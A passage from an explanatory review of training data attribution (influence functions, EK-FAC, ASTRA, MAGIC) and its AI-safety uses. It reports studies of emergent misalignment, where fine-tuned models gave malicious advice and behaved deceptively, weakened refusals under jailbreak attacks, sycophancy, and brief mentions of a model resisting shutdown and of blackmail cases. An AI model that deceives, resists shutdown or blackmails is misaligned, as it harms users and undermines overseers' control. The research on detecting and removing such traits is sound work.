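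Random guessing would give 50%, so before this further training, the model trained on unaltered text had at most a slight preference for the aligned action. The models also chose between two written options, so the experiment does not test whether a more capable model could work out a reason to resist shutdown without having read about one.

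## Tests of influence scores by retraining

Grosse and colleagues tested their calculation by comparing their scores with the PBRF, but this could not show whether a model trained without the highest-scoring texts would behave differently. Other researchers have removed data and retrained smaller models to find out whether a more accurate curvature matrix gives more accurate scores, and whether the top-ranked texts cause a language model's behaviour.

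### The linear data-modelling score

The linear data-modelling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train new models on each subset. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. For one query, the LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs. Researchers then average these correlations over many queries.

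Suppose there are four training examples, and a method scores their effects on the log-probability of the right answer as 5 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and −2 for D. There are six ways to keep half the data:

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Log-probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | −0.4 |
| A, C | 6 | −0.7 |
| B, C | 4 | −0.6 |
| A, D | 3 | −0.9 |
| B, D | 1 | −1.5 |
| C, D | −1 | −1.6 |

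The method ranks the pair A and C above the pair B and C, but retraining reverses them. The two rankings otherwise agree, so the LDS is 0.94. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would not change the LDS, so a high LDS does not show that the predicted effects are the right size.

Researchers usually train several models per subset to average out the randomness of training. This takes so much computation that they have mostly measured the LDS on small networks.

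### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used the LDS to compare five curvature matrices in *Better Hessians Matter*. They trained small networks on 1,617 eight-by-eight-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each combination of depth, width and training length, they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 subsets of the images.

The exact Hessian generally gave the best scores, with the Gauss-Newton Hessian close behind. A block-diagonal version, which ignores the links between layers, came third, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. Each matrix in this list adds one approximation to the one before it, so Hong and colleagues could measure how much each approximation worsened the scores.

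They measured a matrix's error by multiplying training gradients by the matrix's inverse and then by the exact Hessian. A perfect inverse would return the original gradients. The table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total error and to the total fall in LDS for a network with eight layers of 16 units. The columns give the number of passes through the training data.

| Approximation | Error, 10 passes | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | LDS loss, 10 passes | LDS loss, 100 | LDS loss, 1,000 |
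|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of Hessian | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Using EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Dropping the eigenvalue correction, which turns EK-FAC into K-FAC, accounted for 41% to 60% of the error. It was the largest source of error except after 1,000 passes, when EK-FAC's approximation within each layer contributed more.

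The approximations that added the most error to the matrix were not always the ones that harmed the scores most. After 10 passes, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 passes, ignoring the links between layers caused 8% of the error and 47% of the fall. The five methods' LDS values were closer together by then, so the 47% is a share of a smaller fall.

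Greater depth increased the error and lowered the LDS for every method. It also strengthened the links between layers, which is a reason to worry about ignoring those links in large language models. But Hong and colleagues tested only fully connected networks with at most eight layers, and the pattern may differ in transformers. They also discarded directions with almost no curvature instead of using damping. With damping, errors in the small curvature values would matter less.

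Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found the same connection between curvature and accuracy in a wider range of models. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it step by step. Let v be the query's gradient, r the current estimate of the inverse product, and P the damped curvature matrix according to EK-FAC. Each step is

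*r ← r + αP⁻¹[v − (G + λI)r]*

If r were correct, multiplying it by the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, G + λI, would give v, so the bracketed term is the remaining error. ASTRA estimates this error from a batch of training data and uses EK-FAC's inverse to convert it into a correction. The step size, α, controls how much of the correction to apply.

Suppose v is 1 and the true curvature in some direction is 0.01, but EK-FAC estimates it as 0.02. Dividing v by the curvature should give 100, but EK-FAC's estimate gives 50. With α set to 1, the first three corrections raise the result to 75, 87.5 and 93.75, and the sixth raises it above 99. LiSSA's recursion needed almost 500 steps to get that far. Real calculations are slower because the batches are noisy and the steps are smaller, but ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

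ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many of the tests, which included a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Averaging scores from several separately trained models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers. These correlations are much higher than those Bae and colleagues found for single examples, partly because removing half the data has a larger effect.

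Wang and colleagues also found that the LDS fell on two image datasets when they restricted the calculation to steeply curved directions, so the nearly flat directions matter. This is further evidence against methods that discard flat directions, such as Arnoldi iteration, and against stopping LiSSA early. Stopping early has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(step size × number of steps). For a hundred steps of size 0.1, the damping is 0.1, which outweighs any curvature much smaller than 0.1.

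More accurate curvature therefore gives better scores, at least in small and medium-sized networks. But an LDS of 0.6 is well short of 1, and some of the remaining error must come from the assumptions behind the influence formula.

### Removing one kind of sentence from the training text

The LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of removing random groups of examples, but people who use influence functions on language models mostly look at the few top-ranked texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether those texts contain what the model needed to learn.

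In one test, researchers trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had apparently taught the first model to answer these. They then ranked 5 million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten contained the construction.

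Each test question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared K-FAC with two simpler methods. One compares gradients without curvature, and the other, TrackStar, estimates curvature from compressed gradients. The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the percentage of top-ten training sentences that contained the construction.

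| Correct sentence (incorrect version) | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, construction removed | Gradients only | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars (all cars) | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| The boy hurt himself (herself) | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

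K-FAC did best of the influence methods on all four constructions, which is some evidence that curvature helps to find the right texts. But BM25, a keyword search, did as well as K-FAC on the questions, and for words like "himself", all of its top ten sentences contained the construction. It did worse than K-FAC on the other two constructions.

Ranking by the difference between two sentences also makes the task easier than it is in practice, because someone investigating a model's answer usually has no matching wrong answer to subtract. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence, the results were similar for "there are" and questions but considerably worse for "anymore" and "himself".

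They repeated the experiment with facts, such as which country's capital is Warsaw. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact when the training text was a general collection, and at most 26% did when it was Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC here, and both beat the keyword search. The comparison is unfair to the keyword search, because subtracting the wrong answer's score makes it match little more than the name of the right answer.

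Sentences about any one fact made up a tiny fraction of those scored, so 26% is far better than chance. But a user reading the top ten would still find mostly sentences that do not state the fact. Of K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the researchers rescaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

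### The disputed value of the eigenvalue correction

Sindlinger and colleagues left the eigenvalue correction out of their main experiments. In a smaller test with 500,000 sentences per construction, it made little difference. The share of the top ten sentences that contained the construction was 56.1% on average with the correction and 55.9% without it, and the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the correction removed a large part of the error.

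Compression cannot fully explain the difference, because in this test the researchers applied the curvature to full gradients and compressed them afterwards. Damping may explain more of it, since it hides errors in the small curvature values, and Hong and colleagues used none. The two groups also measured different things, and a correction could improve predictions about random halves of the data without changing which ten sentences rank highest. The evidence so far does not justify the correction's extra pass through the data for finding relevant texts in a language model. Measuring the LDS of K-FAC and EK-FAC on a language model would be the most direct way to settle the question, but neither group did this.

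Sindlinger and colleagues also checked query batching with compressed gradients, which Grosse and colleagues had found to cause negligible error. Scores from this method had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC, which raises a doubt about the method. But the check used 16 queries per construction, and the share of relevant sentences in the top ten with this method was at most six percentage points below the best result.

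### Removing the top-ranked sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues counted a top-ranked sentence as a miss if it lacked the construction, even if it had helped the model learn. Many of the misses contained something related. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such sentences matter by removing them. They trained five 67-million-parameter language models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to rank every sentence by its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly show it, about 2.5% of the text. They then trained new models without those 60,000 sentences, using the same starting parameters and data order.

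For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did when they removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. The additional fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less. So did removing 60,000 sentences that directly showed the phenomenon, in the five cases where there were enough to try.

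Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by a median of only 0.3. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on test sentences they had not used for the ranking, so the influence of the removed sentences extended beyond the test items used to rank them.

This experiment is the best evidence that highly ranked texts, as a group, causally affect what a language model learns. It does not show that each sentence mattered, or that the scores predict how large an effect will be. The largest falls were mostly for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where removing data may have disturbed a superficial habit rather than a grammatical rule. The experiment also did not test a method that ignores curvature, so the result supports influence scores in general more than EK-FAC in particular.

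### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

Several studies have found that influence functions are poor at locating the text that states a fact. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the 500 most influential documents for a factual question often lacked the answer. Chang and colleagues introduced an influence method called TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, and found that a keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding texts that stated a given fact.

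One reply is that a model may not have learned a fact from the texts that state it. The fact may appear so often in the training data that no single statement matters much, or the model may have inferred it from related texts. Dai and colleagues' results support this reply for grammar, where sentences that directly showed a grammatical phenomenon never made up more than 34% of the 60,000 most influential.

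Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia that learned 659 of the facts they tested. They then removed every sentence they found that mentioned both names in a fact and retrained the model, which still got 398 of the 659 right (60%). It may have learned these from less direct evidence, but it may also have guessed a common answer or seen the names in a form that the filter missed.

The reply is weaker for the other 261 facts, which the model could no longer answer after the removal. The deleted sentences clearly mattered for these facts, but only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned both names. Some of the rest may still have contributed to the answers, because the researchers also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the names, if that name was not too common. No one has yet removed the top-ranked sentences for a set of facts and retrained the model, as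 Dai and colleagues did for grammar. Until someone does, a surprising text at the top of a ranking could be either a real influence or an error. A keyword search takes less computation and is often better for finding a source that confirms an answer.

### Rival methods

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with gradients compressed by random projection. To reduce noise, it averages over several trained models or checkpoints, so it needs a gradient for every example from each of them. TrackStar estimates curvature in a single pass through the training gradients, but it uses the labels in the training data, which gives the empirical Fisher instead of the true one. It also gives less weight to gradient directions that many queries share. Both methods can reuse their compressed gradients for further queries.

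*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, which accounts for how training proceeded by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. It therefore doesn't assume that training converged, but it needs saved checkpoints and a separate curvature estimate for each segment. The original version estimates curvature with EK-FAC. Replacing EK-FAC's inverse with ASTRA's improved SOURCE's LDS in almost all of Wang and colleagues' tests.

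In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid these approximations by differentiating through the whole training run. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training always produces the same model unless the data change. MAGIC begins with the query's gradient at the end of training and works backwards. At each training step, it records how much the examples in that batch affected the query, then computes how the query depends on the parameters before that step. One pass gives the exact derivative for every training example, without an inverse Hessian.

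With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. It also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly. In the same tests, TRAK and EK-FAC generally had an LDS below 0.4, and on Gemma-2B they did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%.

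These results are hard to compare with ASTRA's 0.5 or 0.6, which came from removing half the data and averaging over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom asked how one particular run would have turned out, and an influence estimate based only on the finished model contains no information about the path that run took. Their results still show that most of the error in earlier methods comes from how they approximate the derivative, at least when little data is removed. A first-order estimate can be almost perfect for a neural network if it follows the training process exactly.

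Training must respond smoothly to small changes in the data, but ordinary training often doesn't, so researchers may have to alter the network or its settings. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe. Researchers can also start the calculation after a few hundred steps, when training has become smoother, but this ignores the influence of the data the model saw before then.

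The other drawback is the computation needed for each query. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a single derivative can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for one query. Each new query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 network, this was 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long to answer a first query. Their total time hardly grows with further queries, so they take less time overall once there are somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Most researchers could not afford even one query on a large pretrained model. Based on the price of Olmo 3's training run, it would cost between $8 million and $14 million.

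## Uses in AI safety since 2023

Fine-tuning a language model costs far less than training it from scratch. A fine-tuning dataset often has between a few thousand and a million examples, so researchers can score every example, change the dataset, and train again to see whether the behaviour changes. Much of the safety work on attribution since 2023 has used this approach.

Grosse and colleagues saw attribution as a way to understand and reduce a model's risks. Their evidence on whether a model that resists shutdown is imitating or planning was weak. Later researchers have mostly turned to the more practical problem of finding the training examples behind an unwanted trait, then removing or changing them so that the next version of the model doesn't have it.

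### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This spread from narrow harmful training to generally harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have produced it by training models on bad medical advice and on examples of models cheating on tasks.

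OpenAI found "misaligned persona" features inside such models that were more active than before the fine-tuning. Steering a model away from one of these features suppressed the misalignment. This suggests that the model learns to play a harmful character, and that the narrow bad habit is only one part of that character's behavior.

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for attribution because insecure code shares almost no words with a harmful answer about, say, a marriage. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%, so the connection was weak in the Qwen model.

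Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether all harmful examples contribute equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and repeated the experiment with bad advice about cars and education. They asked the model 44 questions, ten times each. Some were about its outlook, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and others were about emergencies, such as a pan of burning oil. A second language model rated how well each answer fitted human values. Over 95% of the answers were acceptable before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

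Paulo and colleagues combined all 440 answers into one influence query. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating differed from the average for that question, so aligned and misaligned answers had weights of opposite sign. This cancels much of what the answers have in common, such as being in English. They then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained the model 12 times, with different starting values and data orders. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

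| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | nearly 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Training on a small part of the data produced larger differences. One selection of 5% produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, and another only 20%. The data was also divided into ten equal groups by influence, and each group was used separately for training. The most influential group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than random examples, and the least influential about 20 points less. The influence scores therefore contain information about the whole dataset as well as its extremes.

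However, removing the most influential fifth of the examples did little to prevent misalignment, because the remaining harmful examples were enough to cause it. The scores may also partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task, since training on only the least influential fifth reduced the rate of bad advice in the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

Many of the most influential answers were absurd. One told a person returning to work after three years to say they had been undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential answers were often just poor, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence correlated moderately with ratings of how wrong and overconfident the advice was, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the model less than selecting them by influence. Paulo and colleagues could not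 identify the property that makes an example influential.

Accounting for curvature made little difference in these experiments. EK-FAC did slightly better than gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, and Paulo and colleagues used the faster gradient similarity for ten other models. Rankings computed with one model worked less well for another. For career and education advice, the correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for separate training runs of the same model. A developer therefore cannot rely on a list of dangerous examples that someone else compiled with a different model.

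### Replacing the query with a concept

Ordinary influence functions measure how training examples affect the probability of a whole answer, including its incidental material. In one case, a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring influence on an internal representation of a concept such as "evil" instead.

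At a given layer, the model's activations for a text form a list of numbers, a. A concept direction v is a list of the same length, chosen so that the product v · a is large when the text expresses the concept. One way to find v is to train a probe, a simple classifier that separates the activations for evil answers from those for ordinary ones. Apart from its sign, the influence of a training example z is then

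*∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

where a(q) is the activation for the query. The first factor measures how each parameter affects the strength of the concept. The rest of the formula is unchanged, and Kowal and colleagues still estimate the inverse curvature with EK-FAC.

They also show that two simpler methods approximate this score. Ignoring the curvature and the way parameters affect activations reduces the score to a comparison between v and the direction in which the example pushes the activations. Projection Difference estimates this by computing v · a for the training answer and subtracting the same product for the model's own answer to that prompt. Vector Filter skips the subtraction, so the model doesn't have to generate answers.

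Skipping the comparison with the model's own answer can change the ranking. Suppose training answer A has a product of 8 and the model's own answer has 7.5, while for training answer B the products are 5 and 1. Vector Filter ranks A first. Projection Difference ranks B first, with a score of 4 to A's 0.5, because the model already behaves much like A and has more to learn from B.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Filtering with Concept Influence worked best for the evil trait in Qwen on all four datasets, but Projection Difference reduced Qwen's sycophancy (its tendency to flatter or agree with users) more on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a concept direction.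 Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the harmful examples are only incorrect sums.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57.

Vector Filter, the quickest method, also did best on a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised a score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same 67 with an evil score of 0.8. The evil scores were low throughout, so the safety improvement was small in absolute terms, and the more notable result is that 5% of the data improved instruction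 following as much as the full dataset did.

### Filtering real post-training data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted. Unlike researchers working with deliberately poisoned datasets, they did not know in advance where the harm came from. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

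Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between compliant and refusing answers to 150 such requests. They then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Twenty language models had generated the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%.

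Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset. LESS, a gradient-based method, cost about $320, and a language model acting as a judge cost $500. Both did better than the probe when Xiao and Aranguri removed the smallest number of pairs, but the probe achieved the largest reduction overall. The comparison did not include EK-FAC. Goodfire has since predicted which behaviours a preference dataset would strengthen before any training, and its predictions matched what the model learned with an R² of 0.9.

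Ordinary fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals even if it contains nothing obviously harmful. Reddy and colleagues applied gradient similarity to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, then trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. An automated attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request succeeded up to 22% less often against these models than against models trained on the full dataset. Filtering with a language-model judge helped less. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems written as stories, which contain nothing for a content filter to flag.

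Reddy and colleagues scored the dataset in about an hour on eight H100 processors by leaving out curvature and using only the last four blocks of the network. They argue that curvature is unnecessary for a ranking alone. Including curvature can change a ranking, but the retraining results show theirs was good enough for this purpose.

Both successes involved refusals, and other behaviours have been much harder to filter out. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments on OLMo 3 that ranked training examples using EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a language-model judge. For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", yet removing 10% of the documents did not make the model less likely to tell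 users that their feelings are valid.

Refusal was the main exception. Most of the other behaviours also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on only a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems. They think the model had probably acquired them before fine-tuning, which then brought them out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible for these behaviours, and even a perfect ranking of that dataset would not help explain them.

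The same researchers checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed half of the examples and retrained:

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky advice among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
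| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC was barely better than chance at reducing misalignment, and it took more computation than the probe. The judge took the most computation when the study covered several behaviours.

Paulo and colleagues got a better result from EK-FAC on a similar mixture of good and bad advice. EK-FAC ranked a bad example above a good one 91.7% of the time, compared with 99.98% for WildGuard, but filtering with EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than filtering with WildGuard. Their query contrasted aligned with misaligned answers, which may explain part of the difference. When harmful examples are easy to recognize by reading them, a classifier or a judge is the obvious first choice. Influence scores have a clearer advantage when all the examples look harmful and the goal is to find the ones that matter most.

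### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether influence scores predict the effect of changing a training example's weight, and also tested changing the example's answer. It studied abstention, a model's willingness to decline a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, it used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention across 300 such questions.

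One example that scored as encouraging abstention is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal to give one. One that scored as discouraging it is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", answered anyway with a vague comparison.

The researchers changed 2.5% of the examples and retrained on the data in the same order. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did not help. But when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the answers with polite refusals to guess, the models abstained more often. Replacing the original answers with ones that encouraged responding made the models abstain less. Both changes had larger effects than rewriting random examples, and a similar pattern appeared for refusals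 of unsafe requests.

Influence scores are meant to predict the effect of reweighting training data, so the failure of reweighting is evidence against them. Dai and colleagues saw clear effects on grammar from deleting a similar share of the data, but they trained small models from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model may already be able to abstain. The success of rewriting supports the more modest claim that influence scores can identify the questions where a new answer will have the most effect on the model, which may be enough for a developer who wants to repair a dataset.

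### Weighting examples for activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by shifting its activations while it runs towards those typical of some concept. Developers usually estimate these typical activations from example texts, giving each text equal weight even if it expresses the concept poorly. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses EK-FAC to give more weight to the texts that express the concept best.

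The query consists of prompts with two possible completions. For example, after a prompt about seeing something elegant and tall through a window, one completion mentions a giraffe and the other a cloud. Subtracting the gradient for the cloud completion from the gradient for the giraffe completion removes some of what the two have in common. EK-FAC treats layers separately, so each example text gets its own influence score, and therefore its own weight, in every layer.

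A setting called the temperature controls how unequal the weights are. A text one standard deviation above the average score gets 2.7 times the weight of an average text at a temperature of 1, and 1.3 times at a temperature of 4. The method then looks for the smallest shift that makes the activations for ordinary text resemble the weighted activations for the concept.

Dixon and colleagues report that this method worked better than earlier methods of the same type at reducing toxic language, making a model mention chosen objects, and making its answers more truthful, while largely preserving its general ability. The example texts need not come from the model's training data. Each text's score estimates the effect of training on it, so the scores measure relevance to a concept and don't identify where the model learned it.

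### Research demonstrations and company practice

After the 2023 study, Anthropic hoped to extend influence functions to fine-tuning and to combine them with research on the circuits inside a network. Much of the later work on misalignment has come from outside the largest AI companies. Paulo and colleagues work at EleutherAI, a research group, and received funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, says its open training data and checkpoints made Goodfire's analysis possible.

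Public evidence that any company routinely runs influence functions on its models is hard to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, has sections on monitoring training data and evaluating training environments. An Anthropic summary of safeguards lists monitoring of training environments, alignment assessments, internal monitoring and security controls, but not attribution to training examples. Companies may still use influence functions internally without disclosing it.

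Published investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic more often use methods other than influence functions. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, traced misaligned answers to features inside the model instead of to training examples. At Anthropic, an assessment during the training of Claude 4 helped reveal the behaviour behind the blackmail cases, and Kutasov and colleagues tested remedies by training on new documents.

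OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also measures the effect of data by training on it. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of the documents about AI that Tice and colleagues had published, then imitated the company's usual later training. In chat tests, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about misaligned AIs improved alignment by similar amounts. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a measurable difference, and additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Researchers could not have learned this from influence scores for the pretrained model alone.

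## How the strands came together, and what the case shows about undirected research

Influence functions and K-FAC both existed for years before anyone used them to study the risks of AI. Their history can serve as an argument for funding research that has no safety purpose. The strength of that argument depends on how separate the two lines of work were, who combined them, and who funded the research.

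### From separate literatures to one calculation

Optimizers and influence calculations both rely on the inverse curvature, but the researchers working on them mostly read different papers. The K-FAC paper by Martens and Grosse does not cite Hampel or Cook. It ends with four ideas for future work, none of which involves tracing a prediction to its training data. Two are ways of using parallel computing, and the others are handling noisy gradients better and extending K-FAC to other kinds of network.

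Koh and Liang had a different goal in 2017. They wanted to explain models' predictions so that developers could improve the models, scientists could learn from them, and people affected by automated decisions could understand those decisions. They cited Martens's 2010 optimizer but not K-FAC, which was then two years old.

In 2018, Daniel Ting and Eric Brochu showed that for models trained by maximum likelihood, the Fisher matrix, which K-FAC approximates, can replace the Hessian in the influence formula. In *RelatIF* (2020), Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite used K-FAC itself to calculate influence, three years before the language-model study.

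Barshan and colleagues worked at a company called Element AI and wanted explanations that would make sense to a model's users. Ordinary influence functions kept returning the same odd or mislabelled training examples. For a small image network, the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images came from a pool of only 4,869. To favour examples more specific to the query, they divided each influence score by a measure of the training example's effect on the model as a whole:

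*(influence of z on the query) / √(gᵀF⁻¹g)*

Here g is the gradient of the training example z. The quantity under the root has the same form as Cook's 1986 measure of a case's effect on the fit. With this change, the pool grew to 26,550 images. The images were also more typical, since the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.92 instead of 0.51.

The new denominator requires an inverse product for every training example, rather than one per query. Barshan and colleagues therefore tried several approximations "principally motivated by K-FAC" and used them to calculate the denominators in advance. Their image network had 24,234 parameters, and the largest model in the 2023 study had about two million times as many. Grosse and colleagues describe that study as the first to apply EK-FAC to influence functions, which is a narrower claim than being the first to use Kronecker-factored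 curvature for them.

Roger Grosse co-wrote the K-FAC paper in 2015, the paper that introduced the PBRF in 2022, and the 2023 study. His student Juhan Bae was first author of the 2022 paper and had applied K-FAC to Bayesian neural networks as early as 2018. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said he did the language-model work as a visiting researcher at Anthropic, with Bae and another student, Cem Anil, and that it relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research. Pang Wei Koh had discussed the 2022 paper with its authors, and both he and Percy Liang commented on the 2023 manuscript. By the time of the 2023 study, people from the two lines of work knew one another and were reading each other's drafts.

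Grosse's motives changed over these years. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Roger Grosse*, he writes that his research so far had mainly been about understanding and improving neural networks, and that he intended to focus on safety as much as he could. He told University of Toronto Magazine that he had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful AI would probably end badly, but had thought such AI was far away until progress sped up. He joined Anthropic's alignment team during a sabbatical, according to the University of Toronto podcast *What Now?*. His University of Toronto home page now gives training data attribution as the focus of his work there.

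### What the papers were for, and who paid

The table lists the purpose that each group gave for its paper and the support it acknowledged.

| Paper | Stated purpose | Acknowledged support |
|---|---|---|
| Martens and Grosse, 2015 | Train neural networks faster | Google, the Canadian research council NSERC, University of Toronto |
| Koh and Liang, 2017 | Explain predictions and debug models | Future of Life Research Award, Microsoft faculty fellowship |
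| Barshan and colleagues, 2020 | Give users more intuitive explanations | No grant named; authors at Element AI |
| Bae and colleagues, 2022 | Explain why influence estimates differ from retraining | Ontario, the Canadian government through CIFAR, corporate sponsors |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | Understand and reduce the risks of AI models | No grant named; work done at Anthropic |

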